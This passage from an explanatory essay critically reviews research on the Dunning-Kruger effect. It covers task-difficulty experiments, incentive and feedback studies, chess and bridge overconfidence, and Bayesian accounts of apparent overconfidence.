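In the first experiment, 90 University of Chicago students took either an easier or a harder trivia quiz about their university. On the easier quiz, they placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, almost exactly where Kruger and Dunning's students had placed themselves on the logic test. The bottom quarter overestimated their percentile by 44 points, and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 17. This is the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, so the Chicago students judged themselves much as earlier participants had.

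On the harder quiz, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 39 points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 28. The difference between the two errors shrank from 27 points to 11 and was no longer statistically significant. Burson and her colleagues took this to mean that skilled and unskilled students judged their rank about equally badly, as their model predicts for a task that seems neither easy nor hard.

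The experiment was too small to support that conclusion by itself. The quarters in the three experiments contained only about 6 to 13 students each. Suppose each quarter contained 11 students and their guesses typically differed from the group's average by 20 points. Chance would then typically change the difference between two groups' errors by 8 or 9 points. An observed difference of 11 points would be compatible with no real difference and with a real difference of 27 points, as large as the one on the easier quiz. Failing to find a difference is good evidence of similarity only if the experiment would probably have detected a real one.

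The small groups also weaken a more direct comparison between the two explanations. The unskilled-unaware hypothesis implies that low scorers' guesses should drop the most on a harder quiz. The bottom quarter's guesses were about 5 points lower on the harder quiz than on the easier one, and the top quarter's were about 11 points lower. This is the opposite of the pattern the hypothesis implies, but in groups this small, a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

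The replication by Korbmacher and colleagues, with 756 participants, also supports the broader claim that people rank themselves lower on harder tasks, so that claim does not depend on this experiment.

### Strict and loose marking

The harder quiz was not hard enough to reverse the pattern. The estimates of the lowest and highest scorers still averaged about 5 points too high. For the second experiment, Burson and her colleagues chose more obscure subjects. They asked 40 students to estimate the acceptance rates of colleges, how long pop songs had spent on the charts, and the years in which writers had won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

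They varied the difficulty by changing how close an answer had to be to count as correct. For the Nobel Prize questions, the limit was 30 years in the easier version and 5 years in the harder one. A student who guessed 1950 for a prize awarded in 1962 would be right in the easier version and wrong in the harder one. Both versions required the same kind of knowledge, which might not be true of two quizzes with different questions.

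On the hardest set of questions, the pattern reversed, and the best performers misjudged their standing far more than the worst. The bottom quarter was at the 12th percentile on average and guessed the 24th, an error of 12 points. The top quarter was at the 92nd percentile and guessed the 35th, an error of 57 points. A researcher who had seen only this set might have concluded that skill makes people worse at judging how they compare with others.

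The reversal did not require the low scorers to have any special insight. The top quarter's estimates of their own percentile were only 11 points higher than the bottom quarter's, although their actual percentiles were 80 points higher. In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the corresponding gaps were 6 and 74 points. Students in both studies had only a faint idea of how they ranked. The main difference is that the logic students placed themselves in the 60s and the Chicago students in the 20s and 30s.

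In the noise-plus-bias model, noise alone produces errors of equal size among the lowest and highest performers, and bias makes them unequal. The average size of the two errors therefore gives the effect of noise, and half the difference between them gives the bias.

| Task | Bottom quarter too high by | Top quarter too low by | Noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger and Dunning's logic test | 50 | 18 | 34 | +16 |
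| Easier university quiz | 44 | 17 | 30.5 | +13.5 |
| Harder university quiz | 39 | 28 | 33.5 | +5.5 |
| Hardest set of estimates | 12 | 57 | 34.5 | −22.5 |

The effect of noise is nearly the same on all four tasks, while the bias varies by almost 40 points. The easier quiz provides a rough check on the method, because the average guess of all the students who took it was 12 points above the 50th percentile, close to the bias of 13.5 in the table.

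On these four tasks, the change in the bias accounts for nearly all of the reversal. This does not prove the model, since any two errors can be split up this way. The noise figures also could not have varied much, because students who knew nothing about their rank would have a figure of about 38.

### Why the best students guessed so low

The top quarter's error is the hardest result for Kruger and Dunning to explain. The false-consensus effect can lower a top student's guess to about the 50th percentile, but not much further. If she got four out of ten right and assumes that everyone else did about the same, she should place herself in the middle. The top quarter placed themselves at the 35th percentile, so on average they must have thought that most of their classmates had done better. With about ten students in the group, chance could explain some of the 15-point gap, but probably not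 all of it.

Moore and Healy's model fits better, because it predicts that a student who does worse than she expected will think that others beat her, even if she was one of the best.

### Luck in the trivia scores

The trivia tests were unreliable, so a high rank often reflected luck as well as knowledge. Strict marking probably made this worse. Larrick and colleagues analysed all five topics on which the same 40 students had been tested, and reported that 21% of answers on the hard versions were correct. Suppose every student had a 21% chance of getting each question right. In a set of ten questions, about one student in ten would still get none right, and about one in seven would get four or more. Ranking them by score would put the first group at the bottom and the second at the top, even though all the students knew the same amount.

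Luck of this kind cannot explain the reversal, because it increases the errors of both top and bottom scorers. But it also means that, as with Krueger and Mueller's noisy tests, the top and bottom quarters may differ too little in skill for a real difference in self-knowledge to show. The trivia experiments are therefore better evidence that difficulty shifts people's guesses than that skilled and unskilled people have equal insight.

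Burson and her colleagues also left two of the five topics, hockey results and the wealth of billionaires, out of their analysis. Dropping a test that does not rank people consistently is reasonable, but choosing which results to use after collecting them can make a pattern look clearer than it would in the full data, even if researchers don't intend it. The effect of difficulty does not depend on this choice, because Larrick and colleagues found that students ranked themselves lower on the harder versions of all five topics. The comparison between the top and bottom quarters, however, might have looked different with the other two topics included.

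### Whether the students knew enough to be overconfident

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning also objected to the trivia questions because participants may have known too little for his explanation to apply. Burson and her colleagues had anticipated this and shown that their participants did better than chance. Dunning replied that people who do better than chance overall may still face many questions they know they can't answer, which would give them good reason to rank themselves low.

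As a sign of this, he said that the participants tended to rate themselves below average on all the tasks, which is rare in this kind of research. His description is wrong for the easier university quiz, where the average guess was the 62nd percentile, but it fits the second experiment, where the students placed themselves below average even on the loosely marked questions.

The objection therefore has some force against the second experiment. A student who has never heard of most of the prize-winning writers will notice that she is guessing, and her low estimate of her rank may reflect only that awareness. The objection is weaker against the first experiment, because the bottom quarter on the harder quiz still overestimated their rank by 39 points, so they evidently did not feel that they had been answering at random.

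It also applies only to low scorers. The students who scored in the top quarter on the hardest set were the most likely to know something about the subject, yet they made by far the largest errors. If the questions were so obscure that even these students could not tell how they had done, it is hard to say who could have shown the superior judgement that Kruger and Dunning attribute to skilled people. A defender of their explanation could answer that nobody in this group was really skilled. That may be true when the subject is how many weeks songs spent on the charts, but then the experiment can't strongly support either side.

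### A word game

The third experiment avoids most of these problems. Burson and her colleagues asked 76 students to play a game in which they made as many words as they could from the letters of a longer word. From "planet", for example, a player could make "plant", "plane" and "petal". Some starting words were easier than others.

Scores in the word game were much more reliable than the trivia scores, with reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.78. A student in the bottom quarter was therefore very probably worse at the game than a student in the top quarter.

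The game also partly answers the objection that the participants knew too little. Every student knows thousands of English words and can see that the ones on her list are real, so she isn't guessing as she might be about a Nobel Prize. But she can't see the words she has missed, a difficulty that Dunning and Caputo's Boggle players also had. Kruger and Dunning's explanation should apply to this task, because a player needs the same vocabulary to find a word as to realise that she has overlooked it.

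The results again depended on difficulty. Students at every level of skill placed themselves lower on the harder words, which made the bottom quarter more accurate and the top quarter less accurate. Ehrlinger and colleagues disagree with Burson's interpretation, but they agree that in all three experiments people's estimates of their rank had little to do with their actual performance and a lot to do with whether they got the easy or the hard task.

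### Ranking on one word and measuring on another

Because the students worked on more than one word, Burson and her colleagues could also separate luck from skill. They ranked the students by score on one word and measured how far off the students' estimates were on the other.

Krueger and Mueller's tests had been too noisy for this method to work well. If scores on two tests correlate at 0.17, as on their difficult test, a student at the 12th percentile on one will typically be at about the 42nd on the other, so the "low" group is only slightly below the median. With a correlation of 0.76, she will typically be at about the 19th. Low scorers on one word are then still clearly low scorers on the other, and a real difference in their self-knowledge could show up.

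Burson and her colleagues found that students who had done badly on one word were no worse at judging their standing on the other than students who had done well. This is the paper's best evidence against a strong version of the unskilled-unaware hypothesis, because neither bad luck nor a lack of real differences in skill easily explains it.

Luck probably mattered little in the word game, because moving a low scorer from the 12th percentile to the 19th removes only about 7 points of their overestimate.

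The method does not solve the problem of small groups. With about ten students in each quarter, and guesses that typically differ from the group's average by 20 points, chance would typically change the difference between two groups by about 9 points. A real difference of 10 or 15 points in how accurately skilled and unskilled students judge themselves could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A small difference in insight

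Burson and her colleagues did find some sign that skilled people know more about their standing. The correlation between estimated and actual standing was 0.24 among the better performers and 0.03 among the worse ones. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .06). If the two groups had equal insight, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time.

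Both correlations are low, partly because the better performers all did fairly well and the worse performers all did fairly badly, and it is harder to rank oneself within a narrow range. But the correlations differ in the direction Kruger and Dunning predicted. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.03 means that a student near the bottom gave practically the same estimate as one close to average.

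This check is more useful than comparing the average errors of the top and bottom quarters, because a shared bias changes those errors but not the correlations.

Burson and her colleagues nevertheless regarded differences in metacognition as a minor cause of the pattern. An example shows why this is reasonable even if the difference is real. Suppose the two groups are the upper and lower halves of a class, and guesses in each half typically vary by 20 points. For every 10 points of actual rank, a student's guess then rises by about 3.3 points if the correlation is 0.24, but by only 0.4 points if it is 0.03. The table shows what would happen if students in the middle of the class guessed the 50th percentile on a neutral task, the 65th on an easy one and the 35th on a hard one.

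| How the task seems | Guess at the 12th percentile | Error | Guess at the 88th percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63 | +51 | 78 | −10 |
| Neither easy nor hard | 48 | +36 | 63 | −25 |
| Hard | 33 | +21 | 48 | −40 |

On the neutral task, the low scorers are further off than the high scorers by 11 points, entirely because of their poorer insight. Difficulty has a much larger effect. The low scorers are further off by 41 points on the easy task, but the high scorers are further off by 19 points on the hard one. A difference in insight of this size would somewhat strengthen the usual pattern and somewhat weaken its reversal, but task difficulty would still determine which group looked unaware.

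The example also shows that "minor" describes the effect on average errors. The difference in insight could still be important in itself. If the correlations are accurate, students in the lower half knew almost nothing about where they stood within that half, while students in the upper half knew a little about where they stood within theirs. Someone who wants to know whether poor performers can recognise their mistakes may care more about this difference than about the size of the gaps on a quartile plot.

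The correlations could also differ for reasons unrelated to metacognition. On many tests, low scorers guess more of their answers, so luck has more influence on how they rank among themselves. They can't check whether their guesses were right, so the correlation would be lower among poor performers even if they judged their work as well as anyone could in their position.

In the harder university quiz, Burson and her colleagues took a nonsignificant 11-point difference as a sign that the two groups were alike, but here they allowed that a difference just short of significance might be real. The second reading is more careful, because neither result shows that the groups are the same. With so few participants, a modest advantage for skilled people remains possible in all three experiments.

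### Unskilled by the standards of one university

Using a more reliable word game did not solve the problem of the narrow choice of participants. The University of Chicago is highly selective, and even a student in the bottom quarter there is probably better at making words than most adults. If people lose insight only when their skill falls below a certain level, few of these students may have been below it.

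A narrow range of skill also makes it harder for people to judge their rank. If most players find between 15 and 20 words, finding one or two more can move a player up many percentiles, and she has no way of noticing. Players' estimates will then be only weakly related to their actual rank, as they were in these experiments. People in a more varied group might find it easier to tell where they stand.

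Kruger and Dunning's experiments have the same limitation, since all their participants were students at Cornell, another selective university. The two sets of experiments are therefore fairly comparable, but neither provides much evidence about people with very little skill. They also used tasks the researchers had chosen, and Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that unfamiliar tasks picked to seem easy or hard may not show how people judge themselves on everyday ones.

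## Tests with real exams, money and feedback

Ehrlinger, Dunning, Kruger and two colleagues answered both groups of critics in 2008. They ran the usual experiment at a course exam, a debating tournament and a shooting competition, where people knew the task well and had their own reasons for doing it. They also offered some participants money for judging themselves accurately, in case poor performers knew how badly they had done but would not admit it.

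### A course exam and a debating tournament

In the first study, 124 students on a psychology course estimated their rank and score on a 40-point exam they had just finished.

| Group | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter (33 students) | 15 | 61 | 22.2 | 30.4 |
| Top quarter (27) | 87 | 73 | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| All students | 49 | 68 | 28.5 | 32.0 |

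Ehrlinger and her colleagues then checked how much of this pattern came from luck on the day. The students took a second exam five weeks later, and their ranks on the two exams correlated at 0.52. The standard correction for an unreliable test divides the slope of the line of estimates by this figure, which roughly doubles the slope. The correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of their rank, which was 49 points on the fitted line, by only about 5 points. Their overestimate of their score fell from 8.4 points to 7.2, and the top quarter's underestimate of their score fell from 1.7 points to 0.2.

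The correction made little difference at the bottom because the line was already nearly flat. The top quarter ranked 72 percentile points above the bottom quarter but placed themselves only 12 points higher, a slope of about 0.17. Even doubled, the slope is only 0.33, far from 1.

Luck in the exam scores therefore explains little of the bottom quarter's error. But the correction, like the one in the study by Feld and his colleagues, does not adjust for students' ignorance of their standing. The result is therefore evidence against Krueger and Mueller's point about unreliable tests, but not against their point about imperfect self-knowledge.

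The second study took place at a debating tournament at Cornell. In each of six preliminary rounds, a judge decided which of two teams had won, ranked the four speakers and gave each a score, usually between 22 and 27. The debaters didn't learn these results until all six rounds were over. Of the 108 debaters, 58 estimated their results after at least three of the rounds.

The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates, but they had won 22%. The top quarter also guessed too high, estimating 95% when they had won 77%. Wins are an imperfect measure, though, because the organisers paired winners with winners and losers with losers. A weak team often faced another weak team, and could easily have looked as good as its opponents.

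The judges' scores are a better measure, with a reliability of 0.85. The bottom quarter expected 24.9 on average and received 23.8, while the top quarter expected 26.5 and received 26.4. Correcting for unreliability reduced the bottom quarter's error by only a tenth of a point.

The debaters seem to have known much more about their performance than the exam students did. The top quarter of debaters scored 2.6 points higher than the bottom quarter and expected to score 1.6 points higher. On the exam, the top quarter scored 12.6 points higher but expected to score only 2.5 points higher. Experience may have helped the debaters, but averaging their guesses over several rounds would also have cancelled some random errors.

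### Rewards for accuracy

For the third study, the researchers visited a shooting competition and gave 46 competitors a ten-question test on gun safety and knowledge. The competitors had an average of 34.5 years' experience with firearms. Some, chosen at random, could double their $5 payment if their average confidence in their answers came within 5% of their score.

The bottom quarter scored at the 11th percentile but placed themselves at the 64th. Offering money did not make people more accurate, and low scorers placed themselves even higher when they could earn it. That increase is hard to interpret because the bottom quarter contained only eight people and some competitors apparently confused ranks with percentiles.

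In the fourth study, the reward was much larger. An experimenter showed some students a small pile of hundred-dollar bills and promised $100 to anyone who could say exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had answered correctly, with a smaller prize for coming close. Nobody won the $100, and two students won the smaller prize. Among all 57 students, including those who received no offer, the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 59th percentile when they were at the 14th. The offer had no reliable effect on low scorers or on anyone else.

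In the fifth study, 42 students took a ten-question logic test, and some were told that a professor would interview them afterwards about the reasons for their answers. These students were, if anything, more confident than the others, and the low scorers among them overestimated their rank by more than the other low scorers did. Ehrlinger and her colleagues describe this procedure as making students justify their self-assessments, but the students expected to justify their answers. Students who prepare to defend their answers may well convince themselves that those answers are right.

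Later research also found that money had little effect. In a 2022 working paper, Krawczyk and Wilamowski asked amateur bridge players at a tournament to privately estimate the chance that each contract would succeed. The players' forecasts were poor, and paying for accuracy made no difference. In *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey offered fans of American football either $5 or $50 for predicting the winner of a game. Fans of one of the teams were much more likely than neutral fans to pick that team, even when a correct prediction paid $50.

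These results count against the idea that poor performers inflate their estimates to save face. They don't help decide between the unskilled-unaware hypothesis and the noise-plus-bias model. Under both, people honestly don't know how they did, and a prize gives them a reason to think harder about their scores but no new information about them.

### Errors about oneself and errors about classmates

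A student who ranks herself too high may be overrating her own score or underrating everyone else's. Kruger and Dunning had argued that poor performers mainly misjudge themselves, while top performers mainly misjudge other people. Ehrlinger and colleagues tested this with data from their exam study and from the 1999 studies of logic, grammar and card puzzles. In all four studies, students had estimated their own score, the average score and their own rank.

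The researchers first worked out how students combined the two scores when they estimated their rank. They fitted this equation to each study, with scores expressed as percentages of the maximum:

estimated percentile = constant + *B*₁ × own estimated score + *B*₂ × estimated average score + error.

Across the four studies, *B*₁ was 1.00 and *B*₂ was −0.56. A student placed herself 10 percentile points higher if she thought she had scored 10 points more, and about 6 percentile points lower if she thought her classmates had averaged 10 points more. The error term is the part of each student's percentile guess that these two estimates do not explain.

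They then replaced one estimate with the true figure and kept everything else the same. In their example, a student thinks she got 80% of the questions right, that the average was 60%, and that she is at the 75th percentile. If she actually got 50%, then with the weights above, correcting her score would lower her estimated rank by 30 points, to the 45th percentile. If she were instead wrong only about the average, which was really 70%, the correction would lower her estimated rank by about 6 points, to the 69th percentile.

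| Group | Original estimate | If they knew their own score | If they knew the average score | Actual percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 58 | 28 | 63 | 13 |
| Top quarter | 74 | 79 | 80 | 88 |

Knowing their own scores would have made the bottom quarter much more accurate about their rank, while knowing the average score would have made them slightly less accurate. The two would have helped the top quarter about equally. Ehrlinger and her colleagues concluded that poor performers misjudge their rank because they have little insight into their own performance.

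The calculation shows that poor performers overrated their classmates, guessing that the average score was 70% when it was 61%. Top performers guessed 74%, which was even further off and fits Kruger and Dunning's claim that people who find a test easy assume others do too.

But the method would show that poor performers are mainly wrong about themselves even if everyone had the same insight. Each correction is the size of an error multiplied by its weight. The researchers selected the bottom group for its low scores, so if people know little about their own scores, this group will have overestimated its scores by a lot. The average score is the same for everybody in a class, so there is no similar selection for it.

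Suppose all students, strong and weak, follow the rule

estimated score = 74 + 0.31 × (actual score − 61).

If one straight-line rule applied to every student, a student who got 33% would guess about 65%, and one who got 89% would guess about 83%. The real averages were almost identical. The bottom quarter got 33% and guessed 66%, and the top quarter got 89% and guessed 83%. The calculation therefore can't distinguish a special lack of insight among poor performers from a weakness that everyone shares. It also doesn't show that the students really followed one rule, because a straight line can fit any two averages.

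The calculation also assumes that a student who learns her own score will not change her estimate of her classmates' scores. But a student who finds out that she did terribly will probably decide that the test was hard and that others did badly too. The 1999 training experiment provides a rough check on this assumption. For the card puzzles, the calculation implies that students in the bottom quarter who knew their own scores would have placed themselves at about the 12th percentile. The trained students, who knew their scores fairly accurately, placed themselves at the 32nd.

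Students' mistaken beliefs about their own scores and the average score don't seem to explain all of the error. On average, students in the bottom quarter thought they had scored about 4 points below the average student, yet they placed themselves at the 58th percentile. Correcting both beliefs would still leave their estimate near the 33rd percentile, 20 percentile points too high.

### How hard the tests felt

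The objection that Kruger and Dunning's tasks were not easy counts against the noise-plus-bias model only if the tasks also felt hard. Ehrlinger and her colleagues' own figures suggest they didn't. In the four studies the researchers combined, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 66% of the questions correctly, and both the bottom and top quarters thought the average student had got at least 70%.

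Most people therefore seem to have found the tests manageable, which is when the model predicts high guesses. This largely answers the objection, but it doesn't independently confirm the model, because the low scorers' inflated estimates are part of what the model has to explain.

Their other reply was that poor performers also overestimate their raw scores. When extended to raw scores, the model predicts that errors at the top and bottom will differ in size only when people guess too high or too low overall. The table compares the two, with underestimates shown as negative numbers.

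| Measure | Bottom quarter's error | Top quarter's error | Average of these two | Average error of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course exam, out of 40 | +8.2 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Judges' scores in debates | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Logic test with $100 prize, out of 20 | +3.7 | −0.5 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Logic test with interview, out of 10 | +1.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 | about 0 |

The last two columns match closely. In the study with the interview, students neither overestimated nor underestimated their scores on average, and the best performers were as far off as the worst. The same students ranked themselves 20 percentile points too high on average, and the worst performers were again further off than the best. The bottom quarter guessed 47 points too high and the top quarter 18 points too low.

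This fits poorly with a strong version of the unskilled-unaware hypothesis, which predicts that low scorers make larger errors even when there is no general bias. The evidence is limited, because the two groups in that study had only about 11 and 8 students. The top group also averaged 9.1 out of 10, so they had little room to guess too high.

Ehrlinger and her colleagues had a stronger argument when they objected that Burson's team had chosen tasks to seem easy or hard. The people who did worst on the exam, in the debates and at the gun club were the most overconfident. Whichever explanation is correct, a teacher can expect the students at the bottom of the class to be the most likely to overrate their exam results.

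### Low confidence in high predictions

A student who predicts 80% and gets 55% may have known that her prediction was little more than a guess. To test this, Miller and Geraci (2011), in *Unskilled but Aware*, asked students to predict their exam results and say how confident they were in their predictions. Lower-scoring students overestimated their results by more than higher-scoring students did, but they were less confident in their predictions. Miller and Geraci concluded that the lower-scoring students may be partly aware that they judge their own knowledge poorly.

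Händel and Fritzsche (2015), in *Unskilled but subjectively aware*, ran two further studies, this time asking for estimates after the test, to find out whether students are aware of errors in their overall estimates and in their judgements of single answers. *Grade prediction in the middle east* (2024) again found that weak students predicted high grades with little confidence. After sitting the exam, all students revised their estimates, and the weakest group lowered theirs twice as much as the next weakest. The weakest group had the most room to lower their estimates, but they had evidently noticed that the exam had gone badly.

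Other studies seem to contradict this. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho and colleagues asked 653 college students to estimate their exam performance and rate their confidence in that estimate. Among low performers, those with less accurate estimates were more confident in them. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* (2023) reports that weak students overpredicted their grades throughout the semester and were confident in those predictions.

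The studies may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Miller and Geraci compared weak students with strong ones, while Coutinho's team compared weak students with each other. Weak students could be less sure of themselves on average than strong ones, even if the most mistaken weak students are the most sure.

Low confidence in a prediction conflicts with the popular picture of poor performers who are certain they did well. It is still compatible with a narrower form of the unskilled-unaware hypothesis, because a student can sense that her prediction is unreliable without knowing which of her answers are wrong. It also suggests that some predictions are partly hopes. A student who says she will get 80% may mean that she is aiming for that mark.

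### A term of feedback in Prague

If poor performers overestimate themselves because they lack information, telling them how they are doing should make their estimates more accurate. *Are the unskilled doomed to remain unaware?* (Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann, 2012) tested this on students competing for places in a graduate economics programme in Prague. An earlier version of the paper, *How to undo biased self-assessments* (Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin, 2009), gives the detailed results.

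The students came from many countries and knew little about one another. About 50 of them predicted their midterm results in the first week and again just before the exam in week 5. In week 9, after receiving their midterm results, they predicted their final exam results. The best prediction of each kind won 500 Czech crowns, about five times the average hourly wage.

At first, the students' predictions were almost unrelated to their actual ranks. A student who ranked 10 percentile points higher than another predicted, on average, a rank only 1.4 points higher. That difference grew to 2.6 points by week 5 and 5.2 by week 9. The average prediction also fell, from the 75th percentile to the 72nd and then the 62nd. The next table uses the lines that Krajč and colleagues fitted to the predictions.

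| Time of prediction | Guess at the 12th percentile | Error | Guess at the 88th percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 70 | +58 | 81 | −7 |
| Week 5 | 61 | +49 | 81 | −7 |
| Week 9 | 42 | +30 | 81 | −7 |

The low scorers' guesses improved greatly, while the high scorers' guesses hardly changed. For high scorers, better knowledge of their standing should have raised their guesses, but the group's declining optimism should have lowered them, and the two changes cancelled out. For low scorers, both changes lowered the guesses.

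The experiment had no control group, and the final was a different exam from the midterm, so other things may have contributed to the result. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with the same students. In weeks 1 and 9, the students did two tasks, adding numbers against the clock and judging which of two countries had more people, and then estimated their rank on each. In week 9, a randomly chosen half first learned their week 1 score and rank, along with the group's average score.

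| Task in week 9 | Feedback | Average error in rank | Average size of error | Rise in guess for every 10 points of actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | Yes | +2 | 11 | 7.2 |
| Adding numbers | No | +16 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Comparing countries | Yes | 0 | 28 | 0.4 |
| Comparing countries | No | +20 | 32 | −0.4 |

Feedback almost eliminated the general optimism on both tasks, but it helped students judge their rank only on the adding task. This is probably because people who add quickly in week 1 still add quickly in week 9. The country questions changed between the two rounds, from members of the European Union to the world's 50 most populous countries, so a student's earlier rank was probably a poor guide to the new one. In Burson, Larrick and Klayman's terms, the country task was less predictable.

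The low scorers' progress counts against the idea that people who lack a skill can't learn how they compare with others. But Kruger and Dunning's hypothesis doesn't quite require that idea. Their low scorers failed to learn from reading other students' grammar tests, but judging those tests takes a knowledge of grammar, and understanding a mark or a rank does not.

Some overconfidence remained after the feedback. No student ever predicted finishing in the bottom fifth of the class, though a fifth of them had to finish there. Krajč and colleagues suggest that students may have feared that their instructor would see the predictions, or been unwilling to accept that they were at the bottom. In the published paper, Ryvkin and colleagues report that feedback improved judgements about scores more evenly than judgements about rank. They attribute the low scorers' remaining errors about rank to self-image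 and to differences in how people acquire information.

Feedback does not always help this much. Ehrlinger and her colleagues cite a 2000 study by Hacker and three co-authors, who followed students through a semester. Good students' predictions became more accurate, but the weakest students continued to expect much better results than they got. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* (2021) found that errors persisted among both high and low achievers in an introductory biology course. A student who fails a practice test can still expect to do well on the real one if she plans to work harder, and her practice mark doesn't show whether she will.

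### Players who know how good they are

Competitive games provide a harder test, because regular players already know how they compare with others. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, studied members of a local bridge club over two months, asking them to predict their results before each session. The players knew their relative skill and remembered their past results without bias. They still kept predicting better results than they achieved, even though they learned their actual results after each session. The weaker players overestimated their results the most.

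Simons concluded that the Dunning-Kruger pattern can occur even when weaker players know as much about their standing as stronger ones. A player may know that she usually finishes near the bottom but still expect to "do better this time". Simons cites a similar result from Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), who asked chess and poker players to predict their scores before a tournament. The players overestimated their results, and the weaker chess players did so more than the stronger ones.

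Bridge players making these predictions could hope for good cards and fewer mistakes. Most of the estimates in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 studies, however, concerned tests that students had already taken and whose answers they could no longer change. The bridge results therefore show that optimism can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in those studies.

A much larger study of chess players avoids part of this problem by asking about present ability. Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*. The players had competed for almost 19 years on average. Each had an official Elo rating, a public number that goes up when a player does better than expected and down when they do worse. The researchers asked players what rating would reflect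 their true ability.

On average, players gave a figure 89 points above their actual rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of *d* points should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 89 points, this comes to about 0.63. In effect, the players thought they would score 63 points in 100 games against people with the same official rating as themselves. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

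Some of the overconfident players could have been right, since ratings lag behind an improving player's skill. The researchers checked the ratings again a year later, and only 11.3% of these players had reached the rating they had claimed.

The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were accurate on average. Regression to the mean could account for some of this difference, because players whose ratings are temporarily too low are more common among the low-rated, and these players are right to think they are better than their ratings. The follow-up suggests that there were not many such players.

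APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* uses the chess results to illustrate Dunning's view that people need expertise to recognise that they lack it. But players can read their ratings without being good at chess, so the explanation applies only if weak players distrust their ratings because they don't understand why they lose. A player who can't see that her whole plan was bad might blame one careless move and conclude that she is stronger than her rating. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

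The results are also hard to explain with the noise-plus-bias model. Players who know their ratings should make only small random errors, and a bias that everyone shares would raise weak and strong players' estimates by the same amount. The model could still fit if players partly ignored their ratings and shifted their estimates towards the rating they thought a respectable player would have. Simons's suggestion that optimism may vary with skill is simpler. Weaker players have more room to improve and so may be more hopeful, although few of those who claimed a higher rating had earned it a year later.

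## Whether the errors could be reasonable guesses

Tournament chess players can look up their ratings, so it is hard to excuse them for overrating themselves. Most people in these experiments had much weaker evidence. A student who has just finished a logic test has a vague feeling about how it went and an earlier opinion of her ability. Even if she reasons perfectly from these, she may badly misjudge how she compares with others. Moore and Healy used this idea to explain errors on easy and hard quizzes, and other researchers have asked whether it can explain the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

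### Bayes' rule and the lucky driver

Bayes' rule describes how to change a belief in response to evidence. It multiplies how likely each possibility seemed beforehand, called the prior, by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The result is a compromise between the prior and the evidence, and evidence that fits every possibility about equally well hardly changes the belief.

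*A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) gives the example of a population with equal numbers of low-skilled, medium-skilled and high-skilled drivers. Their chances of having an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero, respectively. At first, nobody knows their own skill, so all drivers think they are equally likely to belong to each group. The table shows what a driver should believe after a period without an accident.

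| Skill | Prior | Chance of no accident | Prior × chance | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/15 | 1/9 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/15 | 3/9 |
| High | 1/3 | 1 | 5/15 | 5/9 |

A driver who has avoided an accident should think it more likely than not that she is in the top third. One in five low-skilled drivers will also have avoided an accident and should draw the same conclusion, so they will be wrong about themselves without having made a mistake in their reasoning.

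Suppose each driver guesses her percentile by averaging the three groups' percentiles, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to belong to each group. Drivers without an accident guess the 65th percentile, and drivers with one guess the 28th. Low-skilled drivers guess the 35th percentile on average, although they are around the 17th. High-skilled drivers all guess the 65th, although they are around the 83rd.

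This is also regression to the mean, but it happens in people's reasoning. Jansen and colleagues call it a psychological explanation rather than a statistical one because people's estimates stay close to what they believed beforehand. As before, regression alone makes the errors at the two ends equal, at about 18 points here. Explaining the unequal errors that Kruger and Dunning found requires a further assumption, such as that people's prior beliefs are too optimistic or that less skilled people have weaker evidence to judge from.

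### How most people can rate themselves above average

In the driving example, the 60% of drivers who have no accident all have good reason to think they are better than average. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that researchers were therefore wrong to treat such majorities as proof of overconfidence. The same reasoning can make most people rate themselves below average on a hard task. If the best jugglers manage a trick 80% of the time, average ones 40% and the worst never, then 60% of people will fail on their first attempt and should conclude that they are probably worse than most.

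Benoît and Dubra also worked out which claims people could reasonably make. Suppose that a share *y* of a group each think they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top share *x*. People who reason correctly can hold these beliefs only if

*q* × *y* ≤ *x*.

If seven people out of ten each had a 50% chance of finishing in the top three, on average 3.5 people would finish in the top three, which is impossible. But six people could each reasonably believe they had a 50% chance. Benoît and colleagues imagine ten people about to take a maths test who discover that six of them have advanced degrees in the subject. Each of those six can expect to finish in the top six, and so has a 50% chance of being in the top three.

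Nearly everyone can therefore believe that they are probably in the top half, as long as they are not very sure of it. If 95% of people each thought they had a 52% chance, the product of the two percentages would be 49.4%, just within the 50% limit.

This argument limits what a majority can prove, but it doesn't show that people reason well. It also applies less directly to Kruger and Dunning's results, because their participants gave percentiles. If people start from correct priors and average over the possibilities, as the drivers did, their guesses must average about 50, but the students in the logic study placed their test performance at the 61st percentile on average.

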